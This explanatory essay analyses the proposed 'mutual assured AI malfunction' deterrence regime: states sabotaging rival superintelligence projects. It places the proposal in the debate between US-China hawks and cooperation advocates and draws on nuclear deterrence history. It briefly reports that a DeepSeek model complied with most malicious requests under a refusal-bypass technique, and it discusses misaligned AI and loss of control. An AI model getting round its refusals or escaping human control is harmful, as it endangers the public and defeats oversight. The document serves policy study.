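# Mutual Deterrence Proposals for Superintelligence and the Divide Between China Hawks and Cooperation Advocates

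## The two camps and the vocabulary of deterrence

Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) is a proposed standoff between rival states, in which any state that tries to gain dominance through artificial intelligence can expect the others to sabotage its project. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) introduced the idea and modelled it on mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff of the Cold War. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang co-founded Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers. When they proposed MAIM, people who think advanced AI is dangerous were already arguing over whether the United States should stay ahead of China or agree with it on limits.

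The argument is about superintelligence, which Hendrycks and colleagues define as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A system that only outplays everyone at chess, or writes better software than most engineers, does not meet this definition. Governments care about superintelligence because it could do research on weapons and on AI itself. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "intelligence recursion" for fully autonomous AI research, in which many AI systems design their successors. In their example, a developer takes one AI that does world-class research at about 100 times human pace and copies it 10,000 times, which nominally equals the labor of a million researchers. Even if the overall speedup were only tenfold, as they assume, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. A state that completed such a process first might hold a decisive strategic advantage,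 meaning a lead so large that no rival, even a nuclear-armed one, could effectively resist. It might also lose control of the process, which Hendrycks and colleagues consider the likely result of running a recursion at full speed.

### Hawks and cooperation advocates

The hawks in this debate are people concerned with AI risk who think the United States must stay ahead of China and cannot rely on an agreement with it. Their strongest reason is that China would exploit American restraint. If American developers slowed down and Chinese developers did not, the Chinese Communist Party would end up controlling the most capable systems.

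Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the company that develops the Claude models, explains why that would be bad. Authoritarian governments have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and powerful AI may remove that need. A government could also field a new military capability within weeks of a model acquiring it. There is also a safety argument, since only 3 of 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. In a US government test that used a common technique for getting around refusals, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American reference models. Anthropic stands to benefit from the chip export controls it recommends, which would hold back its competitors, but that interest doesn't invalidate the worry about one-sided restraint.

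Hawks of this kind also dislike a close race. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told ChinaTalk in February 2025 that if the United States and China were neck and neck at every stage, it would make sense for both to keep pushing the technology forward. To avoid this, Anthropic proposes that the United States secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, mainly by denying China advanced chips, so that American companies have time to test their models and the government can regulate them without fear of falling behind.

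Cooperation advocates hold that safety requires rivals, above all the United States and China, to agree on restraint. Their strongest reason is that a race would end in loss of control or war, whoever was leading. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) is a proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI. It names three dangers of building superintelligence too early: human extinction caused by a misaligned system (one whose aims diverge from those of its makers), geopolitical instability, and misuse. The proposed agreement would halt dangerous advances but let people keep using current, safe applications.

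Racing can lead to disaster through the risks that officials are willing to take. Hendrycks and colleagues draw a comparison with the Manhattan Project. Before the first atomic test in 1945, some of the project's scientists feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable chance of that at three in a million. In an AI race, officials who regarded defeat as intolerable might accept a double-digit percentage chance of losing control. Racing can lead to war more directly, because a government that expects its rival to gain power it cannot counter has a reason to strike while it still can. Beijing may expect an American lead of 12 to 24 months to give the United States that kind of power.

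The camps disagree less about the dangers than about whether China would keep an agreement, or at least get caught breaking it, and whether Americans with a comfortable lead would use it to work on safety.

Many people fit neither label neatly. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wants binding regulation at home as well as export controls. Outside experts would have to test models above a computing-power threshold for cyber and biological risks, loss of control and automated AI research, and the government could block a model's release. Anthropic also supports talks with Chinese experts on AI safety, though it thinks such talks go best when the United States is far ahead. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang are also hard to place because they want tighter controls on chips but also want to stop any state, including their own, from racing to superintelligence.

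### Three strategies in circulation

Hendrycks and colleagues arrived at their proposal by rejecting three others.

The hands-off strategy would place no restrictions on AI developers, chips or models. Its supporters argue that safety testing requirements would slow American companies and let China win. They would sell chips to any buyer and let developers keep publishing model weights, the numerical files that anyone can use to run a model. They see little danger in this because they expect AI to help defenders more than attackers. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the reverse, because an engineered pathogen spreads faster than anyone can develop a cure, and power and water systems often run software that nobody has patched for years. They acknowledge that frequently updated software, such as Chrome, can hold up better. Later evidence supports that exception. Anthropic reports that Firefox's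 developers, with access to one of Anthropic's new models, fixed more security bugs in April 2026 than in all of 2025. A water plant that cannot shut down to install an update would benefit little from such fixes.

Under the voluntary moratorium, the major powers would halt AI development, either at once or when tests revealed a hazardous capability such as hacking or autonomous operation. Hendrycks and colleagues object that militaries want those capabilities. They also think the proposal lacks verification, a way for one state to confirm that another is keeping to agreed limits, so each side would suspect the other of secret work and carry on. They expect states to break their word unless threatened with force. This is a good objection to a halt that rests on trust, but it is much weaker against a halt with inspections and penalties. A cooperation advocate can accept the whole objection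 and ask for a halt with both.

The monopoly strategy would concentrate advanced AI in a single project. One version is an international laboratory, a "CERN for AI", which resembles the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control. Policymakers have shown more interest in a national project. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, has suggested a Manhattan Project for AI. Hendrycks and colleagues picture this as a compound in the American desert, full of chips and top researchers, many of them necessarily Chinese nationals. Satellites could see the compound and missiles could reach it, but Hendrycks and colleagues object mainly on political grounds. They argue that the plan works only if China waits for the United States either to dictate terms or to lose control of what it has built, and they see no reason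 why China would wait.

Most hawks ask for less than a monopoly. Anthropic even objects to the word "race" because it suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good. But the company also expects an advantage in chips to compound into a durable lead, as the best models help build their successors. A foreign intelligence service might struggle to tell a policy of staying well ahead from a bid for monopoly.

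### How deterrence works

Instead of these three approaches, Hendrycks and colleagues propose keeping AI chips and dangerous models from terrorists, strengthening the economy and the military, and deterring rivals. Deterrence means discouraging an act by making it look worse than holding back. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique of the proposal, breaks deterrence into parts and uses American policy on Taiwan as its example.

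The United States wants to deter China from invading Taiwan. The red line, the act that would trigger the threatened response, is the start of a large-scale attack. The threat is American military intervention and severe economic penalties. It is credible only if leaders in Beijing believe that the United States has both the capability to carry it out and the will to do so, given the losses Americans would suffer in a war. Washington deliberately leaves its will partly uncertain, a policy known as strategic ambiguity.

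There are two ways to make an attack unattractive. Deterrence by denial makes it likely to fail: weapons that let Taiwan sink an invasion fleet are an example. Deterrence by punishment threatens costs beyond the failure of the attack, such as sanctions that would leave China worse off even if it took the island. A little algebra shows how the two differ. Suppose a government thinks that an attack has a probability *p* of succeeding and would then bring a gain *G*. It also thinks there is a probability *q* that the other side will impose a punishment of cost *C*. If leaving things as they are is worth *S*, the government holds back when

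*pG* − *qC* < *S*.

Denial lowers *p*, punishment raises *C*, and proof of will raises *q*. The inequality is a fair guide to where deterrence fails, though no government decides by formula. Every quantity in it is the would-be attacker's estimate, so strength that the attacker overlooks does not deter. Deterrence can also fail because *S* is very low. Japan's leaders attacked a stronger United States in 1941 because the peace on offer looked to them like ruin. A threat also helps only if it is conditional, because a government that expects punishment whatever it does gains nothing by holding back.

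Strategists usually consider denial more reliable than punishment, because an attacker may doubt that its opponent will carry out a punishment that hurts both sides. But denial has to come close to guaranteeing failure. When *G* is enormous, even a small remaining *p* may justify the gamble.

The red line must also meet three conditions, according to MIRI: the attacker cannot get what it wants without crossing the line, the deterrer can see when the attacker crosses it, and both sides know where it is. A red line against attacking Taiwan meets these conditions fairly well, since no army can seize the island without attacking it and an invasion fleet is hard to hide. Its main weakness is what strategists call salami slicing, a series of encroachments each too small to justify a war.

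### Mutual assured destruction and the ABM Treaty

Mutual assured destruction (MAD) is deterrence by punishment in both directions. Each side can still destroy the other after being struck first, so neither gains by striking. This depends on enough weapons surviving the first strike. In the 1950s, American analysts worked out that a well-planned surprise attack on an opponent's bombers and missiles might leave it unable to retaliate. Even a large arsenal deters poorly if it cannot survive such an attack, and it makes a crisis more dangerous because its owner has to fire early or risk losing it. Both superpowers therefore put missiles on submarines, which an attacker could not find and sink all at once.

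Missile defenses threatened this arrangement because they were most useful to the side that struck first. If a country with 1,000 warheads lost 950 of them in a surprise attack, the attacker's shield of a few hundred interceptors might well stop the remaining 50, though the full 1,000 would overwhelm it. A rival that saw such a shield being built therefore had reason to fear an attack.

The rival also has reason to build more missiles. The National Security Archive's *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* describes an expected spiral in which defenses would lead the other side to put several independently aimed warheads on each missile, and the extra warheads would raise the pressure for more defenses.

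The two governments dealt with the problem in the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), known as the ABM Treaty. Each promised not to build a nationwide missile defense, but could keep two local sites, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, with no more than 100 interceptors at each. A 1974 protocol cut the two sites to one. The treaty also banned defenses based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. Each side checked compliance with its own means of observation, chiefly satellites, and promised not to interfere with the other's observation or hide anything from it. In effect, each left its population exposed so that the other could be sure of its ability to retaliate.

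Hendrycks and colleagues take the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty as a precedent for leaving AI projects open to disruption. The precedent is encouraging but limited. The treaty lasted thirty years, through some very bad periods in relations between Washington and Moscow, but either party could leave on six months' notice, and President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty at a Glance*, Bush wanted defenses against terrorists and "rogue states", and argued that the two countries no longer needed to base their relationship on the ability to destroy each other.

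### An earlier proposal to enforce a halt

Two years before *Superintelligence Strategy*, a cooperation advocate had already proposed backing limits on AI with the threat of force. In March 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, responded in TIME to an open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. He thought six months was far too short and proposed an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries. Participating countries would track every advanced chip sold and cap the computing power anyone could use to train a model, lowering the cap as training methods improved. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster of chips, participating countries should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", even at some risk of nuclear war.

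Many readers took this as a call for nuclear strikes. In notes added over the next two days, Yudkowsky explained that he meant conventional strikes, even against a country that threatened nuclear retaliation. He still supported the taboo on using nuclear weapons first. He gave Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor as the closest precedent. He conceded that enforcing an agreement against countries that had never signed it would be extraordinary, and he did not expect governments to adopt the plan.

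In the vocabulary of deterrence, Yudkowsky's proposal in TIME sets an early and fairly visible red line at the building of a large computing cluster, and backs it with a threat of denial. Yudkowsky insisted that the allies announce the threat well in advance, because a country that expected them to back down might build the cluster anyway and start a war nobody intended. As MIRI points out, the proposal assumes that outsiders can detect dangerous AI development and stop it in time. MAIM depends on the same assumption. The two plans differ in who makes the threat. Yudkowsky wanted a coalition, ideally including both the United States and China, to act against any country that stayed out. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expected the two powers to threaten each other, which could begin without a treaty.

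## What mutual assured AI malfunction means

Hendrycks and colleagues derive the standoff from what states would fear and what they could do about it.

### From fear to restraint

A state that builds superintelligence will either keep control of it or lose control, as the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* explains. The state can use a system it controls against its rivals, while losing control endangers everybody. A rival government therefore has reason to fear the project whether or not anyone could control a superintelligence.

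In the podcast interview *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), Hendrycks said advanced AI might show the state that controlled it where nuclear submarines and mobile missile launchers are, or help it design a missile defense that works. Either would weaken rivals' ability to retaliate, which MAD depends on. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, his colleague at the Center for AI Safety, worry less about any single weapon than about how quickly a state with superintelligence could develop and field new ones. They don't think promises would help, since Russia, for example, would take little comfort from an American assurance that superintelligence would be used only for peaceful purposes.

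A major power could also easily disrupt a large AI project. Frontier data centers cost billions of dollars and give off so much heat that developers cannot easily put them underground. Most AI companies protect their secrets too weakly to keep out a capable intelligence service. The best chips come through supply chains that a powerful state could block for months or years. A developer could fix some of these weaknesses, but Hendrycks and Khoja expect the work to take so much time and effort that the developer would fall behind its competitors.

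Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to act against rivals' AI projects because they have the motive and the means. They call an attack on such a project a "maiming attack". Intelligence agencies and cyber commands already spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it when much less is at stake, so the early moves would require no major policy change.

The last step is restraint, because a government that expects its rivals to wreck its project before completion gains little by starting it. In the inequality *pG* − *qC* < *S*, sabotage works mainly by lowering *p*, the chance that the bid succeeds. The loss *C* is modest by nuclear standards, since sabotage destroys a project rather than cities. MAIM is therefore mostly deterrence by denial, and it may fail if sabotage only delays a project or if fear of war keeps rivals from acting. Restraint is also more attractive because a state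 that gives up its bid for dominance can still develop and sell ordinary AI, which can keep *S*, the value of leaving things as they are, fairly high.

Restraint depends on what leaders believe, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz lists the necessary beliefs in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*. Leaders must take superintelligence seriously and be confident that at least one other major power does too. They must also expect that power to escalate if they go ahead, and the escalation either to succeed or to end in total war. Mowshowitz points out that North Korea built nuclear weapons after betting, correctly, that nobody would go far enough to stop it.

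### What would trigger sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues most want to deter an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out research fully autonomously. Hendrycks and Khoja distinguish this from today's AI-assisted research, which people still direct. Hendrycks and colleagues assume that AI labor nominally equal to a million researchers would speed up overall progress only tenfold, which leaves plenty of room for bottlenecks such as a shortage of chips for running experiments.

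A speedup of that size can turn a small gap in time between rivals into a large gap in capability, which is what threatens a state. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, researchers sympathetic to much of the paper but skeptical of its deterrence scheme, put China about six months behind the United States in 2025 and doubted that either country would get far ahead. A defender of the paper argued in the comments below the article that if American developers began a recursion and progressed ten times faster, a six-month delay would leave China behind by the equivalent of five years of progress at the old pace. The paper therefore treats a recursion as a bid for dominance, while steady improvement in AI products might not count as one.

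A recursion would also make loss of control more likely, because few people would be watching the work. Hendrycks and Khoja expect even a country's allies to object, since a stronger ally wouldn't help them if nobody could control the AI it had built.

Hendrycks thinks a dangerous AI capability should trigger sabotage only if it threatens the balance between the great powers. An AI with expert knowledge of viruses would mostly be useful to terrorists, he told Frazier, so the powers would instead have a shared interest in keeping it from spreading.

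Hendrycks imagined a recursion that might yield superintelligence about a year after it began, and Hendrycks and Khoja cite projections of months to years, which would leave rivals time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the red line need not be precisely defined, because ambiguity can also deter and governments can clarify what they would not accept through continuing talks. Critics doubt that outsiders could distinguish a recursion from highly automated research.

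### A prediction and a recommendation

Hendrycks and colleagues argue both that a MAIM standoff will arise by default (descriptive MAIM) and that states should preserve and stabilize it (normative MAIM). Wildeford and Delaney complained that they could not tell which claim the paper was making.

In the comments on their article, one person replied as an author of the paper and defended its red lines. Another conceded that the distinction between its descriptive and normative claims "could have been clearer in the paper." The descriptive claim is that states can already spy on and cripple rival AI projects, and have an incentive to do so when a rival seems likely to get far ahead or lose control. The normative claim is that states should keep AI projects vulnerable even as technology changes, for instance if developers learn to train powerful models with fewer chips or spread the work over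 many sites. In a note recommending his later essay with Hendrycks, Khoja wrote that it perhaps made a better case for AI deterrence than the original paper.

The commenter's version of descriptive MAIM is fairly modest, since states could have both the ability and the incentive to sabotage a project and still not do it. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* states a stronger version that is easier to test, which is that Chinese sabotage, or the threat of it, will keep the United States from developing superintelligence on its own. Delaney assumes for simplicity that the United States is ahead, though the roles could be reversed. The claim holds only if China expects an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless and responds with sabotage that delays American development by at least six months, and the United States then backs down rather than risk a world war.

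Delaney puts the first at about 70% and each of the other two at about 60%, given that the earlier ones hold. Multiplying these gives roughly 25% for all three. The figures are one researcher's judgment, but they show why "default" may be too strong a word, since the whole sequence can be unlikely even when each step is more likely than not.

Hendrycks was more cautious in conversation than the word "default" suggests. He told Frazier in March 2025 that he was describing where the world might be later, and that China was probably not thinking in these terms yet. He expected that to change as more officials came to believe that very powerful AI could arrive within the decade. The descriptive claim is a forecast about governments that see the situation as Hendrycks does. Publishing the forecast may help make it true, since governments that read it may come to expect sabotage and prepare for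 it. This is probably one reason the two claims were easy to conflate.

Delaney suggests judging whether states should want such a standoff by comparing three outcomes: a crisis over sabotage that ends in nuclear war, a negotiated slowdown, and an American race to superintelligence that China does not disrupt. The slowdown is more valuable if the extra time helps researchers solve alignment, the problem of making an AI system's aims match those of its makers. People who have a low opinion of a future shared with China will value it less.

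Suppose, for illustration, that the race offers a 50% chance of solving alignment and the slowdown an 80% chance. Suppose also that a shared future is worth 80% as much as one led by the United States, and that nuclear war and failed alignment are worth nothing. The race then has an expected value of 0.5 and the slowdown 0.64. If MAIM leads either to war or to the slowdown, it is better than the race as long as the chance of war is below about 22%. A hawk who values a shared future only half as much as a US-led one would reject MAIM even if it carried no risk of war, because the slowdown would be worth only 0.4. A cooperation advocate who thought a race almost certain to end in disaster would accept a much higher risk of war.

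A person can therefore accept either claim and reject the other without contradiction. A hawk may agree that China would try to sabotage an American project and conclude that the United States should protect that project better. Someone else may like the standoff but think governments will be too slow or timid to bring it about without encouragement.

### The escalation ladder

Hendrycks and colleagues describe an escalation ladder, a ranked series of responses a state could make to a rival's AI projects. It begins with spying on the projects, followed by covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical attacks on AI facilities, and finally wider hostilities unrelated to AI itself. Hendrycks told Frazier that physical strikes would be "pretty needless", because states could disable a project by less hostile means. Delaney's own ranking goes as far as the use of nuclear weapons, though he considers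 the extreme steps far less likely than the mild ones.

Spying comes first because a state must know what its rival is doing to judge whether to go further. Each later step is supposed to be partly a message. A mild attack signals that the rival has done something unacceptable, and leaves both governments time to negotiate before either escalates further. Delaney adds that escalating gradually might convince American officials who would otherwise dismiss a Chinese threat as a bluff.

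The ladder is also meant to be useful against a state that refuses to stop. Such a state would have to spend money and effort protecting its project, which would slow it down. It might also switch to less alarming methods if rivals tied their threats specifically to recursion. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that if the state rejected talks and kept going after several warnings, other states would have good evidence of its intentions and a stronger justification for what they did next.

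Covert sabotage fits awkwardly into this scheme. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, MAIM does not require the victim to know who attacked it, because the risk of sabotage deters regardless of who is behind it. This is true of deterrence by denial, since a developer that expects its project to fail for some hidden reason has less cause to start. But a warning works only if the other side knows who sent it and why. If engineers blame a failed training run on faulty equipment, their government learns nothing about what its rival will tolerate.

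### Measures to keep the standoff stable

Without preparation, a state might attack too early, hit the wrong target or start a war by accident. Hendrycks and colleagues propose several measures to prevent this. The simplest is to make the escalation ladder clear in advance. If each government knows what the other is prepared to do, and knows that its own intentions are understood, a limited cyberattack on an AI project is less likely to look like the start of a general war.

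They also want developers to build large data centers far from cities. During the Cold War, strategists discussed "city avoidance", which meant aiming nuclear weapons at military bases rather than cities. Putting data centers in remote places would likewise help spare cities. Hendrycks told Frazier that a state might disable a data center by cutting off its power, and that this would be much more provocative if the same power plant also supplied a city. Delaney would also keep data centers away from important military sites, presumably because an attack on AI equipment there could look like an attack on the armed forces.

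Hendrycks and colleagues want states to leave their AI projects open to disruption rather than fortify them, which is probably the measure military planners would dislike most. This condition is known as mutual vulnerability, and it resembles the way the ABM Treaty left populations open to retaliation. A half-finished bunker is especially dangerous because rivals have a reason to attack before it is completed and they lose their chance to interfere. The commenter who separated the descriptive and normative claims suggested that a state could threaten to sabotage any project that tried to build a large underground data center. The same person warned that a promise of all-out retaliation would have a similar effect to fortification, since it would also make rivals afraid to interfere.

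The mutual vulnerability includes each side's secrets. Hendrycks told Frazier that American companies should not try to make their security proof against a superpower. Doing so would take years and hurt their competitiveness, partly because many of their best researchers are Chinese nationals, and he thought the added secrecy would make the standoff less stable. Yet the nonproliferation part of the same strategy calls for guarding model weights like classified intelligence, to keep them from terrorists. Together, these recommendations require security that stops terrorists but lets a foreign intelligence service see enough to be reassured. A spy who can watch a project may also be able to steal the model, and hawks are unlikely to accept that risk.

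States would also need to tell dangerous projects from ordinary services. A data center that answers customers' questions may look much like one that is running a recursion, and a nervous government might attack both. Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of sabotage would give states leverage to demand openness from each other instead of relying on spying alone. They cite the Open Skies Treaty, which let its members fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory to check for military preparations. The treaty is a reasonable precedent for mutual observation, but the United States left it in 2020, so it is no better evidence than the ABM Treaty that such an agreement would last.

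AI-assisted inspections are a more speculative way to provide this openness. A human inspector who examined a rival's code would learn valuable secrets, but an AI system installed at the site could examine the code and report only whether the project was keeping to agreed limits. Both governments would have to trust the AI, and each would suspect the other of tampering with it. This would move part of the problem of trust from the inspectors to the people who build and check the AI.

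Hendrycks and colleagues also suggest joint off-switches, which would give rival states an agreed way to shut down a dangerous project without attacking it. If either state could operate the switch alone, it might shut down a harmless project during a trade dispute. If both had to agree, the state running the project could refuse, and its rival would return to threatening sabotage.

A government can move its own data centers, publish its own warnings and decline to build bunkers without anyone's permission, but it needs an agreement to inspect a rival's code or share an off-switch. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this, saying that minimal forms of MAIM need no new treaties, while more stable forms include verification and enforcement. More stable forms therefore depend more on the kind of agreement that hawks distrust. But states would negotiate this one under threat, and each could still sabotage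 the other if the agreement failed.

### How MAIM differs from other policies

Despite its similar name, MAIM is meant to stop states from building a dangerous AI system at all, whereas MAD is meant to stop them from firing nuclear weapons that both sides already have. Under MAIM, rivals respond before the system is finished, so a state needs no protected arsenal for striking back after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this approach to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. MAIM involves ordinary sabotage of AI projects rather than AI systems attacking one another, a reading the commenter thought he saw in Wildeford and Delaney's critique.

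This answers some of the criticism that MAIM fails to meet the conditions for MAD. But if the two work so differently, the fact that nuclear powers have avoided nuclear war is much weaker evidence that MAIM would keep the peace. The record of attempts to stop countries from getting nuclear weapons would be a better guide, and it includes failures such as North Korea.

A first-strike doctrine is a plan to attack an opponent's forces before they can be used, usually to win a war or avoid losing one. MAIM calls for a conditional threat against one kind of project, and a rival can avoid attack by not undertaking it. If the threat fails, however, the state that made it has to strike first or back down. Strategists usually call an attack preemptive when the enemy is about to strike and preventive when the danger is further off. Hendrycks and Khoja use the word preemption, but sabotaging a project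 that might produce superintelligence in a year looks more like prevention, which is harder to justify. They reply that a bid for total dominance could itself count as an act of war, so that sabotage would be self-defense.

Export controls limit what a rival can build, whatever its intentions. A Chinese company that cannot buy advanced chips won't get them by promising to avoid a recursion, so the controls give it no reason to avoid one. They also leave the country that imposes them free to race, whereas MAIM would threaten an American project as much as a Chinese one. Hendrycks and colleagues want both MAIM and chip controls, but they rely on the controls mainly against rogue actors.

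MAIM also differs from a moratorium on AI development. Hendrycks told Frazier that he did not expect companies to stop voluntarily, and that states could go on competing over robots, chips and drones as long as nobody tried to be first to superintelligence. But the two policies overlap, since MIRI describes MAIM as limiting AI development at home while using the threat of sabotage to make rivals do the same. On that description, MAIM resembles a moratorium on a single activity. A state that threatened its rival over a recursion while running one of its own could hardly expect the rival to hold back.

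### How the standoff would end

Hendrycks and colleagues oppose a fast intelligence recursion by one state acting alone, but they do not want states to give up superintelligence for good. In their conclusion, they imagine AI spreading through the economy and raising living standards. Leaders who profit from this would see more to gain from trade and less from confrontation, and relations between the powers might relax. States could then undertake a slow recursion under multilateral supervision, accepting very little risk and agreeing beforehand on how to share the benefits.

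Hendrycks told Frazier that such a project would come "much later on". He and Khoja later described MAIM as a way to prevent destabilizing development "for some years", until states can move to deterrence they can verify. Hendrycks and Khoja think the threat of sabotage would help bring about that change, because governments are unlikely to accept intrusive inspections without a strong reason.

The hopeful part of this account is the move from threats to good relations. Trade and growth may give leaders more to lose, but they also fund chips, laboratories and better ways to hide them. States that have spent years preparing to sabotage each other's AI projects may find it hard to run one together. Delaney thinks the outcome will depend largely on verification. If the two powers can confirm that neither is cheating, they may have time to develop superintelligence slowly and safely. Otherwise,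 each will be tempted to start a secret project before the other does.

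## What the proposal asked of each camp and offered it

Deterrence is one of three parts of *Superintelligence Strategy*. The others are nonproliferation, which means keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and other rogue actors, and competitiveness, which means using AI to strengthen the economy and the armed forces. The package looks like a compromise because it offers hawks and cooperation advocates each something they already wanted and asks each to give something up. The authors' backgrounds add to that impression, since Hendrycks had spent years warning about catastrophe from AI, while Schmidt and Wang had argued that the United States must beat China.

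### The authors before March 2025

In 2023, Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. Two years later, he told Frazier that he put the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 50%, down from about 80% some years earlier. He was advising xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and thought developers could fairly easily add the safeguards chatbots needed against misuse. He expected most of the reduction in risk to come from how the United States, China and Russia dealt with one another.

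Schmidt chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which in 2019 urged the government to spend more on AI research and keep using export bans to protect its lead over China (TechNode, 2019). In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, which introduced the commission's final report in 2021, Schmidt and Work wrote that "we must win the AI competition". They pointed out that a single plant, separated from China by 110 miles of water, made the vast majority of the most advanced chips, and they asked for perhaps $35 billion to revive American chip manufacturing. They also wanted more skilled immigration and faster military adoption of AI. The competitiveness part of *Superintelligence Strategy* repeated all of this four years later.

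But Schmidt's commission opposed ending all joint research and technology trade with China, as Klein reported in the South China Morning Post. Schmidt (2022) warned in an essay that AI might disrupt the premises of nuclear deterrence. At the Aspen Security Forum that July, he called for a deterrence regime for AI similar to MAD, according to Vice's *Eric Schmidt Thinks AI Is as Powerful as Nukes*. AI Business, in *Eric Schmidt calls for superpowers to adopt a Cold War approach*, quoted him as saying that the powers might need a "deterrence treaty" and that neither government had anyone ready to negotiate it. MAIM avoids this problem because a standoff can begin before anyone negotiates.

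Wang was the clearest hawk of the three. Albergotti (2025) reported in *Scale AI CEO to Trump* that on January 21, 2025, Wang took out a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post telling the new president that "America must win the AI war." In an accompanying letter, which Scale AI published, he asked the government to put more of its AI spending into computing power and data, make every federal agency ready for AI by 2027, and plan for much more energy. Scale sells data and works for the Defense Department, so it stood to gain from this advice. The letter proposes no understanding with China. About six weeks later, Wang put his name to a paper that warned against an American bid for monopoly. He may have seen no conflict, since MAIM lets the United States stay ahead as long as it doesn't turn its lead into dominance. In April, Wang (2025) was still telling Congress, in *Statement by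 Alexandr Wang*, that the country must stay ahead of China.

### The terms of the exchange

| Term | For hawks | For cooperation advocates |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking and control of AI chips | Stronger enforcement of export controls | Records that could support a later agreement |
| Domestic chip plants and military AI | A stronger position against China | Rivalry continues in everything short of superintelligence |
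| No solo bid for superintelligence | They give up the hope of monopoly | They get a delay |
| AI projects left open to disruption | They accept that China can reach American projects | Both governments have a reason to accept inspections |
| Enforcement by threat of sabotage | Restraint does not rest on trust | They give up the hope of restraint without force |

Hawks and cooperation advocates are closest on chips. The Center for AI Safety says governments should track high-end AI chips, monitor shipments and stop smuggling. The chips themselves could help, for example by reporting their location or letting a remote inspector verify which software they are running. Hendrycks and Schmidt would also limit what the best chips are authorized to do and let federal agencies shut down illegal distribution. Hawks want much of this to enforce export controls, and Yudkowsky's 2023 proposal for a worldwide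 moratorium also involved tracking every advanced chip sold.

But they would use the tracking for different purposes. Hendrycks told Frazier that the United States and China could work together to keep chips from rogue actors, since neither gains if terrorists acquire dangerous AI. Anthropic wants to keep advanced chips out of China to protect an American lead. China has a reason to help with a tracking system aimed at terrorists, but much less reason if Washington also uses the records to keep chips out of Chinese data centers. So the more hawks get what they want from chip controls, the less likely cooperation advocates are to get a Chinese partner.

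The other nonproliferation measures are less divisive because neither camp has much reason to oppose them. Developers would guard model weights and build in safeguards against misuse, much as DNA synthesis companies screen orders for dangerous sequences. Hendrycks estimated that testing a model for malicious uses took about a week. Zvi Mowshowitz was not convinced that such safeguards could withstand determined users.

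Hawks get nearly everything they ask for on chip manufacturing, because Hendrycks and colleagues want the United States to make AI chips at home. In March 2025 Hendrycks considered chips the main American advantage over China and thought the two countries were about even in models and data. American and allied companies accounted for more than 90% of the value added in the AI chip supply chain, but the chain ended in Taiwan, and many forecasters gave at least a 20% chance of a Chinese invasion within the decade. Hendrycks also told Frazier that China was spending roughly $50 billion a year on its chip industry, about as much as the entire CHIPS Act of 2022, and that much of the American money had gone to Intel, which made no serious AI chips.

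Deterrence relies partly on the fragile chip supply that Hendrycks and Khoja describe. If the American supply chain no longer ran through Taiwan, China would find it much harder to block. China would lose one of its less violent ways of stopping an American project and would have to rely more on cyberattacks or physical damage. Hawks may welcome this, but it would weaken the mutual vulnerability that cooperation advocates are supposed to get in exchange for accepting the rivalry.

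Competitiveness also covers drones, intelligence work and AI-assisted military command. At home, AI agents would have to take reasonable care not to harm the public, look after the interests of the people they work for, and not lie. Governments would cushion the economic disruption from automation. Cooperation advocates could support the domestic measures without reservation. To support the military measures, they would have to accept an arms competition in everything except superintelligence. Some would find this hard because arms competition creates suspicion, which makes agreements difficult.

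Hawks' largest concession would be to give up turning an American lead into lasting dominance and to leave American projects where China can watch and damage them. Hendrycks thinks China can already watch them. He told Frazier that American AI was "basically an open book" and that one previously unknown flaw in Slack, the messaging program, could expose the internal discussions of four leading developers. If he is right, hawks would only be giving up the attempt to stop surveillance that is already happening. But he also thinks the United States should get better at spying on foreign projects and prepare cyberattacks against their data centers and power plants. American projects would therefore be exposed first, and hawks would have to trust their own agencies to make China's projects equally exposed.

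In return, the hawks would not have to trust China. If China broke a promise not to attempt superintelligence, the United States could sabotage the project without first proving a breach to an international body. This answers their main objection to an agreement, if American intelligence detects the project in time.

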